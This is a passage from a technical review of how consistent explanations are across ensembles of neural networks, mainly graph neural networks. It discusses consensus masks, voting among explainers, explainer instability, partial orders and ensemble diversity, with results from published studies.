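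On the bird photographs, the consensus matched the birds' outlines better than any single network did, with both explainers. The measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if every pixel of the bird ranks above every pixel of the background. With LIME, single networks ranged from 0.34 for AlexNet, an old and inaccurate architecture, to 0.64 for DPN131. In repeated random draws, committees of about 15 networks did nearly as well as the full 85, as expected from the averaging formula.

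An explanation can match a bird's outline without showing the evidence a network used. One network might recognise a species from the beak alone, while others use the wing or the tail. The mean of their explanations would then score better against the outline than any faithful explanation of a single network, as with the molecule that has two benzene rings.

Li and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how close a network's explanation was to the consensus and how accurate the network was.

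| Data | Explainer | Networks | Correlation of accuracy with closeness to the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LIME | 81 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | SmoothGrad | 81 | 0.78 |
| Birds | LIME | 85 | 0.91 |
| Birds | SmoothGrad | 85 | 0.88 |
| Cars | LIME | about 20 | 0.95 |
| Flowers | LIME | about 20 | 0.88 |
| Food | LIME | about 20 | 0.91 |

If accurate networks tend to use the same parts of an image, those parts are more likely to be the real evidence. But much of the correlation between accuracy and closeness to the consensus comes from the difference between weak and good networks. On ImageNet with LIME, AlexNet had an accuracy of 57.5% and a closeness of only 0.59. Among 16 ResNet-family networks, all fairly accurate, the positive correlation disappeared. ResNet18 had an accuracy of 71.5% and a closeness of 0.82, while a version of ResNet152 had an accuracy of 80.1% and a closeness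 of 0.79. Distance from the consensus may therefore help identify a poor network, but it is not much use for choosing between good ones.

The composition of the committee may also favour the consensus. Many of the 81 networks are ResNets or close relatives such as ResNeXt and Res2Net, so a network can come close to the average by resembling this family. Li and colleagues argue that the choice of committee hardly matters. They formed 20 other committees, in which the ResNets' closeness scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with their scores in the full committee. However, all 20 contained the same 16 ResNets and only 10 to 20 other networks, so these 16 made up 44% to 62% of each committee. A committee without ResNets would have been a harder test.

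Li and colleagues showed users the explanations of two networks for the same image and asked which better revealed how the network made its prediction. The users' answers ranked five networks, from DenseNet161 down to AlexNet, in the same order as their closeness to the consensus. Since users can't see how a network reasons, they probably preferred explanations that covered the object, which makes the result further evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

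Li and colleagues note that their photographs mostly show one main object, and that the consensus may not match the outlines when several objects appear together. Many graphs resemble the photographs with several objects. A molecule can contain several groups that affect its label, and no group stands out against an empty background. There is also no set of eighty different GNNs trained on the same molecules, so a graph committee would have to be smaller, and its models would probably be more similar to one another.

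### How many retrained networks are enough

A laboratory that retrains its ensemble from new seeds will want the new explanations to resemble the old ones. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, measured how large an ensemble must be to achieve this. They used ordinary feedforward networks on tables of financial data, such as the features of a loan application. For each of five datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights and discarded those whose accuracy was more than a percentage point below the mean.

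From these they drew 50 ensembles at a time with no members in common. The largest ensembles had 20 members each, so the 50 together used all 1,000 networks. This avoids the overlap that probably makes EE's ensembles look more consistent than they are. The main measure is the share of inputs for which two ensembles give the same five most important features, each with the same sign. The measure is strict because a single different feature counts as complete disagreement.

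On HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, explanations from two single networks almost never selected the same five features. Explanations from ensembles of 12 networks did for about 40% of the inputs. On Adult Income, ensembles needed 20 networks to reach 60% agreement, even though that dataset has only six features. Agreement was higher on Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), rising from 50% for single networks to 95% for large ensembles.

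One reason for such differences is that agreement on the top five features depends on how close the features' average scores are near the cut-off. Suppose two features are candidates for fifth place, their average scores differ by 0.1, and the difference varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation is normal, two ensembles of four networks put the features in the same order 62% of the time, and two ensembles of 16 do so 83% of the time. If the average scores differed by only 0.05, two ensembles of 16 would agree 62% of the time, so halving the gap means that four times as many networks are needed for the same level of agreement.

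In graphs, the gap between two edges' scores can be exactly zero. If the input records only the atoms' elements and which atoms are joined, a GNN cannot distinguish the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of nitrobenzene, and an explanation computed from its output should score them equally. If an explanation may select only one of them, the choice is arbitrary, however many networks are combined. Researchers who compare ensembles by their top k edges should choose k carefully or treat tied edges as a group.

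Because training 12 or 20 networks takes a lot of computation, Ley and colleagues tried two ways of adding members that need less. The first, weight perturbation, makes 50 or 100 copies of a trained network, adds random noise to the weights or biases of one layer in each copy, and averages the copies' outputs. On HELOC, 20 such copies of a single network raised the average share of top-five features shared by two explanations from about 0.62 to 0.74. Noise in the first layer worked best, and noise in deeper layers usually brought no improvement.

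The second is mode connectivity, which relies on an earlier discovery that two trained networks can often be joined by a path of weights along which the loss stays low. If ω₁ and ω₂ are the two networks' weights, the path is

φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and training adjusts θ so that networks along the path also predict well. Every value of t then gives another usable network. To save computation, Ley and colleagues trained the two ends and the path together, which took about as much computation as training two separate networks. They also combined the two methods by perturbing the networks sampled along each path.

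The table gives the percentage of inputs with an identical top five when every ensemble starts from four trained networks. The explainer is SmoothGrad.

| Dataset (features) | Single networks | Plain ensemble | Perturbed | Connected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (23) | 6 | 25 | 43 | 39 | 55 |
| German Credit (70) | 1 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Adult Income (6) | 29 | 48 | 54 | 53 | 61 |
| Default Credit (90) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
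| GMSC (10) | 57 | 75 | 76 | 82 | 83 |

With plain gradients as the explanation, the combined method needed two trained networks instead of 12 to reach 40% on HELOC, and four instead of 20 to pass 60% on Adult Income. But on German Credit with DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, it only equalled the plain ensemble at 27%, and mode connectivity alone did worse, at 22%.

Four networks with 100 noisy copies each need less training than a plain ensemble of 20, but explaining one loan application takes 400 passes instead of 20. The extra passes hardly matter for small tabular networks, but they might for control flow graphs with tens of thousands of nodes.

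Large enough ensembles drawn from the same pool will agree whether or not their common average is right. Ley and colleagues found that as noise increased, the explanations could keep growing more similar while the networks' accuracy fell, so they limited the noise to a level that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. It is also unclear whether the substitutes that need less computation approach the same average as a large plain ensemble. Two perturbed ensembles can agree because noise has smoothed both in the same way. Comparing each with the average explanation from several hundred plain networks would show how much of the gain is real.

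It is unclear how far the numbers carry over to GNNs. Ley and colleagues used no dropout or weight decay because these might have made the networks more alike, so networks trained with them might need smaller ensembles. But all 1,000 networks shared one architecture and one set of training settings, and an ensemble with several backbones would have more variation to average out.

### Ten explainers for one network

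Another way to pool explanations is to keep the same network and vary the explainer. Shokouhinejad and colleagues mention RankFusion, an earlier method for malware graphs that combines scores from several explainers in the hope of more stable results. Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison on images, applying ten attribution methods to two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on ImageNet and three sets of medical images. They used each method to pick the 20 most important patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

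They combined the ten rankings by a plain mean and by four voting rules. Two of the rules, the Borda count and Kemeny–Young, appear in the theory above. Reciprocal rank fusion gives a patch 1/(c + r) points for rank r in each list, where c is a constant, so high ranks count for more. The Schulze method compares the patches in pairs, then compares the strongest chains of victories between each pair in both directions.

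Many of the ten methods work in similar ways. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP variants all multiply some form of gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. Occlusion and feature ablation both blank out parts of the image and measure the effect. If the gradient-based methods share a mistake, it can outweigh the other methods' results in the pooled explanation.

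Xu and colleagues argue that voting works only if the rankings scatter around the truth the way the voting noise model assumes, so they also tested each rule with a filter.

1. Take the n best explainers and combine their rankings by the voting rule.
2. Treat the combined ranking as the true one and measure how far each explainer's ranking is from it, across many images.
3. Use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether these distances fit the noise model.
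4. Keep the smallest n that passes.

The table shows two of Xu and colleagues' measures for ResNet-18. Fidelity (F_d) measures the network's accuracy after the 20 patches have been replaced by an average colour. Consistency (C_d) compares the network's predictions before and after the replacement, whether or not the original predictions were correct. Xu and colleagues define it as the percentage of predictions that change, but they count lower values as better, so the figures only make sense as the percentage that stay the same. Low values on both measures mean that the network's predictions depended on the patches.

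| Combination | ImageNet, F_d | ImageNet, C_d | DermaMNIST, F_d | DermaMNIST, C_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain mean | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, unfiltered | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank, unfiltered | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
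| Schulze, unfiltered | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, unfiltered | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The plain mean did worse than the best single explainer in all four columns. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, every filtered rule beat the best explainer on both measures. On ImageNet, the filtered rules did better on fidelity but worse on consistency, where the best explainer scored 0.34 and filtered Borda 0.37 (lower is better). Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that filtered ensembles consistently improve on the best explanation. In a further ImageNet test, the researchers masked everything except the 20 patches, and fidelity was 0.62 for the best explainer and for all four filtered rules.

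A user who already knew the best explainer would therefore gain from voting only sometimes. Identifying it requires masking tests, which can be run on any network because they need no annotations. Voting does not save the user this work, because the filter also requires identifying the best n explainers.

The filter measures how the rankings scatter around their consensus. It uses the ensemble's own output in place of the true ranking, so it cannot test whether the explanations are correct. If all ten explainers overrate a high-contrast patch of background, the consensus will too, and the distances will look just as orderly as if the patch mattered. The evidence that filtered explanations are better comes from the masking tests, which measure what the network responds to rather than what the image shows.

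Even as a test of scatter, comparing the raw distances with a falling exponential curve would reject votes that fit the noise model. In that model, the probability of each individual ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the true ranking, but the number of rankings at each distance also varies. In the earlier example with three bonds, the true ranking is twice as likely as either of the two rankings with one wrong pair, so a distance of one is as likely as a distance of zero.

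The filter may also help simply because it drops the explainers outside the best n, and leaving out weak ones would improve most averages. One could check this by combining the best three or five explainers, once by vote and once by plain mean, without any test of the noise model.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained separate networks on subsets of the data with no images in common, to make their explanations more independent. Pooling these explanations gave no meaningfully different results from pooling those of networks trained on the same data. They conclude that a lack of independence does little harm in practice. But using disjoint subsets may not have made the errors much more independent. Random subsets of one dataset contain the same coincidences, so if most photographs of a species show it on water, that will be true in every subset. The networks could all learn to rely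 on the water, and the explainers would have the same weaknesses when applied to each network. Networks trained on data collected in different places, or by different laboratories in the case of molecules, would have less in common.

### Explaining the averaged prediction

All the methods so far, except Ley and colleagues' ensembles, explain each model separately and then combine the explanations. Another approach is to average the models' predictions first and explain the average. The two approaches give the same result for attributions that are linear in the model, but generally not for a search that selects a subgraph.

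Wong and colleagues (2024) used this second approach in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published in *Nature*. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They then trained ensembles of GNNs on the results and used the ensembles to predict the properties of about 12 million more compounds.

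For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for a rationale, a small part of the molecule that has high predicted activity by itself. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, starts with the whole molecule and trims pieces from its periphery, keeping the rest connected. It runs the predictor on what remains and favors sequences of cuts that have led to high scores. Since it needs only a predicted score, it can treat the whole ensemble as one model.

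The result is one connected piece of a molecule, so a chemist can search a catalogue for other compounds that contain it. Twenty separate searches on twenty networks might return twenty different pieces, and the edges that most of them share may not be connected. The explanation also describes the same predictor that chose the compounds.

But averaging the scores hides disagreement between the networks. A piece might average 0.5 because every network scores it 0.5, or because half score it 0.9 and half 0.1. The search treats both pieces alike, although in the second case half the scores do not support the piece as a reason for activity. Recording each network's score for the final rationale would recover this information with almost no extra work.

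Wong and colleagues bought and tested 283 compounds. Active compounds were more common in the structural classes the rationales had suggested. One class worked against two kinds of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and it reduced the number of bacteria in mice infected with MRSA.

These results confirm that the ensemble's predictions hold for compounds nobody had tested for this purpose, which masking tests and annotated benchmarks can't confirm. They also offer some evidence that the rationales describe real chemistry. If the search had returned arbitrary pieces of the molecules, we would have little reason to expect active compounds to cluster in the classes built on those pieces.

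However, this support is indirect. A compound has a rationale only if a small part of it still scores highly on its own, and this may be more common among compounds that the ensemble already scores highly and correctly. Comparing compounds with equal predicted activity, with and without rationales, would show what the rationales add. Compounds that share a rationale are also likely to resemble each other in other ways, so a high rate of activity among them does not prove that the rationale is the active part. A chemist could test this by altering only the rationale, then only the rest of the molecule.

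The laboratory results also do not show that the rationales are faithful to the ensemble. A compound's effect on bacteria does not depend on which features the networks used to predict it. The networks might have responded mainly to another feature that usually accompanies the rationale in the training compounds, and still predicted just as well. Checking faithfulness requires changing the input and running the networks again. The search does part of this by scoring the rationale alone, which tests whether it is sufficient for a high prediction but not whether the prediction would fall without it.

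The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* presents this work as an advance over black-box discoveries such as halicin, an antibiotic that an earlier deep-learning search found without a mechanistic explanation. As evidence, it cites halicin's low structural similarity to known antibiotics, about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure shows that halicin was new, but not that its discovery lacked an explanation. A rationale marks the part of a molecule that raises the predicted activity, but it doesn't explain the biological mechanism. Finding out what that part does inside a bacterium takes separate experiments.

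## Comparisons of equally accurate models: what disagreement shows

Averaging and voting treat disagreement between explanations as error. Much of it may be, but equally accurate networks can also disagree because they reach the same label from different parts of the graph. Disagreement can have three sources:

- The explainer is unstable. A post-hoc explainer that starts from random values can return different masks for the same trained network.
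- The scores are redundant. Networks that all rely on the same edges can spread spare importance over different ones, as in the example of the benzene ring and its nine extra bonds.
- The networks use different evidence. Each mask may then be right about its own network.

Only explainer instability and redundancy are noise. When networks use different evidence, averaging their masks removes information about how each one works.

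### Two motifs that each suffice

Suppose a graph contains two motifs, A and B, and either is enough to determine the label. Five networks all classify the graph correctly. Three rely on A, so their masks give A's edges 0.9 and B's edges 0.1. The other two rely on B, so their masks reverse these scores. The mean mask gives A's edges 0.58 and B's edges 0.42.

As with the two benzene rings, the mean mask describes none of the five networks, because each relies heavily on one motif and very little on the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the mean mask selects only A, which is wrong for two of the networks and leaves out half of what matters for the task. An intersection at the same threshold selects nothing, although each network's prediction clearly depends on one of the motifs.

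Adding networks to the ensemble would not help. If 60% of all networks trained this way rely on A, the mean approaches 0.58 and 0.42 as the ensemble grows. Two large ensembles would therefore produce nearly the same mask, even though it does not describe any network in either.

If motifs A and B always occur together in the test data, accuracy does not show that some networks rely on A and others on B. A network that relies on A makes no more mistakes than one that relies on B. Their predictions would differ only on graphs that contain one motif without the other.

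The same five masks could also come from an unstable explainer. Suppose every network detects both motifs and outputs "yes" if it finds at least one. An explainer that searches for a small sufficient subgraph could then return either motif, depending on its random start, and the split of three As and two Bs would be due to chance. Rerunning the explainer on each network can help distinguish the two cases. If a network relies on A alone, a good explainer should return A every time.

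### Rerunning the explainer on one network

In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how much explanations vary when only the explainer's random choices change. They trained a three-layer GCN on each dataset, ran each explainer five times and compared the highest-scoring edges. The table shows the average SHD for Mutag and for Tree-Grid, an artificial graph made by attaching 80 small grids to a binary tree.

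| Explainer and dataset | Top 1 edge | Top 2 | Top 4 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 0.86 | 1.85 | 3.14 | 4.39 |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 0.74 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| GNNExplainer, Mutag | 1.12 | 1.74 | 3.40 | 4.78 |
| PGExplainer, Mutag | 0.91 | 1.53 | 2.57 | 3.42 |

Each replaced edge adds 2 to the SHD, so an SHD of 4.39 means two runs of GNNExplainer shared about 3.8 of their top six edges on average. On Mutag, the top edge differed between two runs in 56% of comparisons.

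PGExplainer's SHD on Tree-Grid was lower for the top four edges than for the top two. Its runs usually selected the same four edges but ranked them differently, so comparing only the top two would make it look less stable than it is.

This instability barely showed in the AUC. GNNExplainer's AUC on Mutag averaged 74.9% with a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so the runs were about equally plausible even though they selected different edges. PGExplainer averaged 83.7% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Miao and colleagues changed the network along with the explainer's seed, and PGExplainer's standard deviation on Mutag was 17.1 points. The two groups' set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests most of the larger spread came from changing the network.

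Zhao and colleagues give an example from a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, treating each word as a node. The sentence is about a film that won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts, and the network correctly labels the sentence positive. In one run, GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts". In another, it selected "win academy awards", which comes from the negated part of the sentence.

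They attribute such results to the explainer's objective, which requires only that the selected subgraph give the same prediction as the full graph. Several subgraphs may meet this requirement, some only because the network responds oddly to graphs unlike those it was trained on. To fix this, they also require the network's internal vectors for the subgraph to resemble those for the full graph. To measure the resemblance, they compare the vectors' distances to about 20 reference points, which are the centres of clusters of vectors from other graphs.

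On Tree-Grid, this roughly halved GNNExplainer's SHD for the top six edges, to 2.21, and cut PGExplainer's by about 90%, to 0.13. On Mutag, SHD fell proportionally less, to 3.95 for GNNExplainer and 1.86 for PGExplainer. Since the improvement required no change to the network, much of the original disagreement was noise from the explainer.

An explainer can also hide differences between networks. Zhao and colleagues trained two networks on graphs like those of the Spurious-Motif benchmark. Each graph joins one of three motifs to a base, and the motif determines the label. In one training set the bases were unrelated to the motifs, and in the other, biased set each motif tended to appear with a particular base. The network trained on the biased set was 99.4% accurate on similar data but 76.5% accurate when the bases were unrelated to the motifs, so it must have relied partly on the base.

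PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both networks, with an AUC for the motif's edges of 0.711 for the unbiased network and 0.748 for the biased one. With the added requirement, the AUCs were 0.795 and 0.266. The second pair of scores shows that the networks relied on different evidence, but 0.266 may exaggerate the difference. An AUC below 0.5 means that the explainer mostly ranked the motif below the rest of the graph, whereas a network that ignored the motif would have been right only about a third of the time on the unbiased data.

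### Dividing disagreement between the model and the explainer

Zhao and colleagues varied only the explainer. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the explainer and the model separately, though on tabular data rather than graphs. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing absent features with values from a sample of other rows, called the background. Hwang and colleagues first kept the same trained model and drew new backgrounds, then kept the explainer's settings fixed and trained new models.

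The experiments used four datasets and several kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks. Changing the model generally caused more disagreement than changing the background on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows. Changing the background caused more on the two large datasets, which had about 45,000 rows each.

This is probably because more training data makes the trained models more alike, while the background had 100 rows in every case. The explainer's share therefore depends on the computation available as well as on the data. With a background of 1,000 rows, it would probably be smaller on the large datasets.

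The disagreement extended to the top feature. On Give Me Some Credit, one of the large datasets, it differed between two runs of SHAP on a transformer network in 42.9% of comparisons. The distances between the lists of scores were small, but several features had similar scores, so slight changes could reorder them. The same problem affected features close to the cut-off in Ley and colleagues' ensembles.

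Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background rows with a few weighted cluster centres. Repeated runs then gave much more similar explanations, but these were further from the explanations based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations differed substantially from the full-data explanation in their top three features, compared with 6% for ordinary random backgrounds. The cluster-based explanations are not necessarily wrong, since a different background defines a different Shapley value, but their stability does not show whether they answer the original question.

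Some of the disagreement that appears to come from the models on German Credit may come from the explainer, because the seeds did not fully control which combinations of features SHAP tested. A budget of 1,024 combinations covers every combination of eight or ten features, but German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 combinations.

### Changing the architecture

Comparing models with different architectures adds another difficulty, because an explainer may work better on some architectures than on others. In *BAGEL* (2022), Rathee, Anand and colleagues applied nine explainers to four architectures. In one test, on movie reviews turned into graphs of words, they removed the parts an explainer had marked and measured how far the network's score for its prediction fell, averaged over several explanation sizes.

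With a GCN, removing the parts marked by GNNExplainer barely changed the score (−0.01), while removing those marked by GradCAM, a gradient-based method, lowered it by 0.29. With a GIN, the score fell by 0.32 for GNNExplainer and 0.27 for GradCAM. So if GNNExplainer gives different masks for a GCN and a GIN, the networks may use different words, or GNNExplainer may have failed on the GCN.

Rathee and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about plausibility. When an explanation does not match the passages that people marked, either the network or the explainer may be responsible, and they consider it impossible to separate the two. Agreement is also ambiguous, since GradCAM's score of 0.67 on one measure of plausibility for all four backbones could mean that the networks used equally plausible evidence or that the score hardly depends on the network.

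Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, examined the effect of architecture more broadly, using twelve explainers, eight architectures and six datasets. They note that several earlier comparisons tested only a GCN. A shorter paper by the same group, *Understanding how explainers work in graph neural networks*, reports results for one dataset, in which half of 1,000 random graphs contain a three-by-three grid. The group excluded architectures that could not reach 95% training accuracy.

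Averaged over the explainers, explanations were most faithful for GCN and most plausible for ChebNet, which gathers information from several steps away in one layer. GIN ranked last on both measures, although it classified every test graph correctly. Longa and colleagues could not say why GIN was so hard to explain.

The ranking does not isolate the effect of how a network aggregates messages. The GCN had three layers while the GIN and ChebNet had two, and the results do not show how much scores varied across seeds. The comparison between the GCN and Set2Set was more controlled, since Set2Set used the same layers but replaced the final sum over nodes with a recurrent network. Set2Set was harder to explain, so even the pooling step can affect the masks.

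In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs from Barabási–Albert graphs, and every network reached 100% accuracy. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links join random pairs of nodes. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which creates a few hubs.

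Each node's input consisted of four numbers:

- its degree, or number of neighbours;
- the average degree of its neighbours;
- its clustering coefficient, the share of its neighbours' possible links that exist;
- its core number, the largest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours.

GNNExplainer's scores for these features changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the internal vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient scored consistently low. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the dominant feature because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, but it often scored no higher than the core number or the neighbours' average degree.

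The explanations may still be correct despite this mismatch. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node adds three links, almost every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density vary. A neural network could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart by core number, without using degree directly. As with the two motifs, several features are informative enough to separate the classes, so equally accurate networks may use different ones.

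Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that the variation between seeds could come from the networks, GNNExplainer or both. They compared networks trained with different seeds but did not rerun GNNExplainer on a single network, so they cannot separate these causes.

### Keeping only what every model agrees on

An ensemble can leave two features unranked when its models disagree on their order, instead of averaging the disagreement away. In *Partial order*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) rank feature i above feature j only if every model does. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs have no order.

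In the example with two motifs, suppose all five networks score a third edge C at 0.05. All five then rank A and B above C, but only three rank A above B. The mean ranks A above B and B above C. The partial order keeps only the rankings that all five networks share, so it places A and B above C without ranking A against B. It still keeps more information than an intersection at a threshold of 0.5, which would select no edges.

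Laberge and colleagues treat noise from the explainer separately. They estimate each attribution many times and compute a confidence interval for it. After converting all attributions to absolute values, they count a model as ranking i above j only if i's interval lies entirely above j's.

One test of the method used ordinary neural networks, trained with different random choices, on a dataset of house prices with 20 features. For the most expensive house in the test set, the mean of the integrated gradients ordered all 190 pairs of features, but 1,115 networks agreed on the order of only 34. All the networks ranked the area of the first floor as the most important feature. The mean ranked the lack of a second floor third, with an average effect of about −$17,000, but there was no other feature that all the networks ranked below it.

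On data about bicycle rentals, 988 networks agreed on the order of four of the 21 pairs of features. The mean across the networks ranked very low humidity first as a reason for an unusually small number of rentals, but the networks disagreed so much about humidity that the partial order did not rank it against any other feature.

Laberge and colleagues conclude that the mean often contains untrustworthy information. That is fair if the reader takes the mean ranking to describe all the networks or house prices themselves. But attributions such as integrated gradients are linear in the model, so the mean correctly explains the predictor that averages the networks' outputs. If that predictor sets the price, the lack of a second floor is its third most important feature. The partial order instead shows what holds for every network.

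As the ensemble grows, a partial order also changes more predictably than a ranking based on the mean. Adding a network can reverse the order of two features in the mean-based ranking, but in the partial order it can only remove a ranking between two features, never reverse it or add one.

The drawback is that small ensembles keep rankings that a larger set would remove. A single network's order for the house contained about 145 rankings that did not hold across the full set of 1,115 networks. Even with 128 networks, up to 30 of the 190 pairs could still differ from the final result. So many networks are necessary because a small sample can easily miss rare disagreement. If 1% of networks disagree with a ranking, five networks drawn at random would all support it 95% of the time, 128 networks would all support it 28% of the time, and 1,000 networks would almost never all support it.

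This strictness makes the result depend on the worst network in the set. Laberge and colleagues excluded networks that predicted less accurately than a random forest, but a network that passes that test can still reach one prediction in an unusual way. A softer rule could keep every ranking that holds in at least 95% of the networks. However, if A ranks above B in 95% of networks and B ranks above C in 95%, A is only guaranteed to rank above C in 90%, so this rule, unlike the strict one, could keep the first two rankings and drop the third.

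Nor does unanimity rule out an error that all 1,115 networks share.

### How different the members are

Agreement between five networks means less if they are nearly the same. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, examined ensembles whose GNNs differed only in their random seeds. On eight datasets, they measured how much more probability an ensemble of five gave to the correct answers than a single network did.

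The gain from ensembling was below 1% in classification, compared with about 20% in well-known results on images. In regression, it was typically about 5% and reached about 14% on one dataset. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse, meaning that the networks' predictions differ too little to measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of an ensemble's members into one network, that network generally performed worse than a single member. The members therefore had different weights, even though they computed almost the same function.

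Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for tasks that label individual nodes. Message passing mixes neighbours' vectors, so predictions tend to change gradually across the graph. Dirichlet energy measures this smoothness. For simple graphs, it is the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends.

Take three nodes in a row. The training labels fix the predictions at the ends at 0 and 1, and the middle node's prediction is x. The energy is

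x² + (1 − x)² = 0.5 + 2(x − 0.5)².

If the networks' average energy is at most ρ, the variance of x across networks is at most (ρ − 0.5)/2. With ρ = 0.6, for example, it cannot exceed 0.05. Vieira and colleagues prove a general version:

total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ,

where E_min is the lowest energy that fits the training labels exactly, and λ is larger when the other nodes are well connected to the labelled ones. Networks can therefore disagree much only if their predictions are less smooth than the labels require or if some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones.

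The bound allows more disagreement when neighbouring nodes tend to have different labels. This fits the results, since the regression dataset with the largest gain has that property. But the bound does not cover tasks that label whole graphs, which include most of the molecule benchmarks for explanations. The evidence for these tasks is empirical. On the molecule dataset MolHIV, an ensemble of GINs gained less than 1%, but only 3.5% of the molecules are positive, which limits how much predictions can differ.

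These results concern predictions, but networks that make the same predictions can have different explanations. The networks that rely on motif A and those that rely on motif B make the same predictions whenever both motifs are present. The random-graph classifiers were all perfectly accurate, but their feature scores varied. Redundant masks are also possible when networks make similar predictions.

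If networks trained from different seeds also behave alike on partly masked graphs, a stable post-hoc explainer will return nearly the same mask for each. Five matching masks are then only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the networks' errors are highly correlated and averaging can remove only a small part of the error.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles*, compared 20 ways of making GNNs differ on 14 node-classification datasets. They measured diversity as the share of nodes that one network in a pair classifies correctly and the other does not. Changing the random seed produced the least diversity. Changing settings such as dropout produced more, changing the architecture more still, and training on different subsets of the data the most.

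Making models more diverse can make them less accurate. When Deng and colleagues divided the training nodes of Amazon-Ratings, a network of products, into two random groups and trained a network on each, accuracy was 10.9 points lower than for a network trained on all the nodes. Two such networks may disagree only because both learned too little.

Their measure also cannot detect when networks reach correct answers for different reasons. It is zero for any two networks that make no mistakes, even if they rely on different motifs. To find out whether an ensemble's explanations are independent, researchers would have to measure how the networks respond to altered graphs, not just their errors on ordinary graphs.

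### What each design can identify

An experiment can separate explainer noise from differences between networks by running the explainer several times on each network. Suppose the score of an edge in run r on network m is

sₘᵣ = μ + aₘ + eₘᵣ,

where μ is the overall average, aₘ is network m's deviation from it and eₘᵣ is random noise from the explainer. If aₘ has variance τ² and eₘᵣ has variance ω², repeated runs on one network vary by ω². Single runs on different networks vary by τ² + ω², and averages of R runs per network vary by τ² + ω²/R.

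In the example with two motifs, the variance of A's score is about 0.15 if 60% of networks rely on A. Averaging ten runs per network doesn't reduce it, because each network gets the same mask every time. If instead every network accepts either motif and the explainer returns A in 60% of runs, the variance across single runs is also about 0.15, but averaging ten runs per network reduces it to about 0.015.

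| Design | Possible sources of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of an explainer on one network | Explainer instability |
| Built-in masks from networks with different seeds | Redundant scores or different evidence |
| One post-hoc run on each of several networks | Any of the three |
| Repeated post-hoc runs on each of several networks | Any of the three, but with explainer instability measured separately |
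| One post-hoc run on each of several architectures | Any of the three, or an explainer that works better on some architectures |

Fixing the explainer's seed across networks does not replace repeated runs. GNNExplainer would start from the same random mask each time, but gradient descent could still reach different solutions because the networks differ. Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that the explainer always makes, such as PGExplainer's failure to show that a network used the base of the graph.

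None of these designs distinguishes redundancy from different evidence, because both are lasting properties of a trained network. Suppose two self-interpretable networks score motif A at 0.9, and one of them also scores motif B at 0.9. That network may use B, or its classifier may ignore B despite the high score. The mask is the same in both cases and on every run, so telling them apart requires changing B and checking whether the prediction changes.

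## Perturbation tests: which model does a combined explanation describe?

Perturbation tests change the input graph and measure how the prediction responds, so they can show whether a network uses the edges that its mask marks. When the mask comes from an ensemble of networks, the researcher must also choose which predictor to run, because each test result applies only to that predictor.

### Keeping or removing the explanation

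Let f(G) be a network's output for a graph G, c(f(G)) the class it predicts and Gₛ the explanation. In their work on self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues define two tests:

FID− = 1 if c(f(Gₛ)) ≠ c(f(G)), and 0 otherwise

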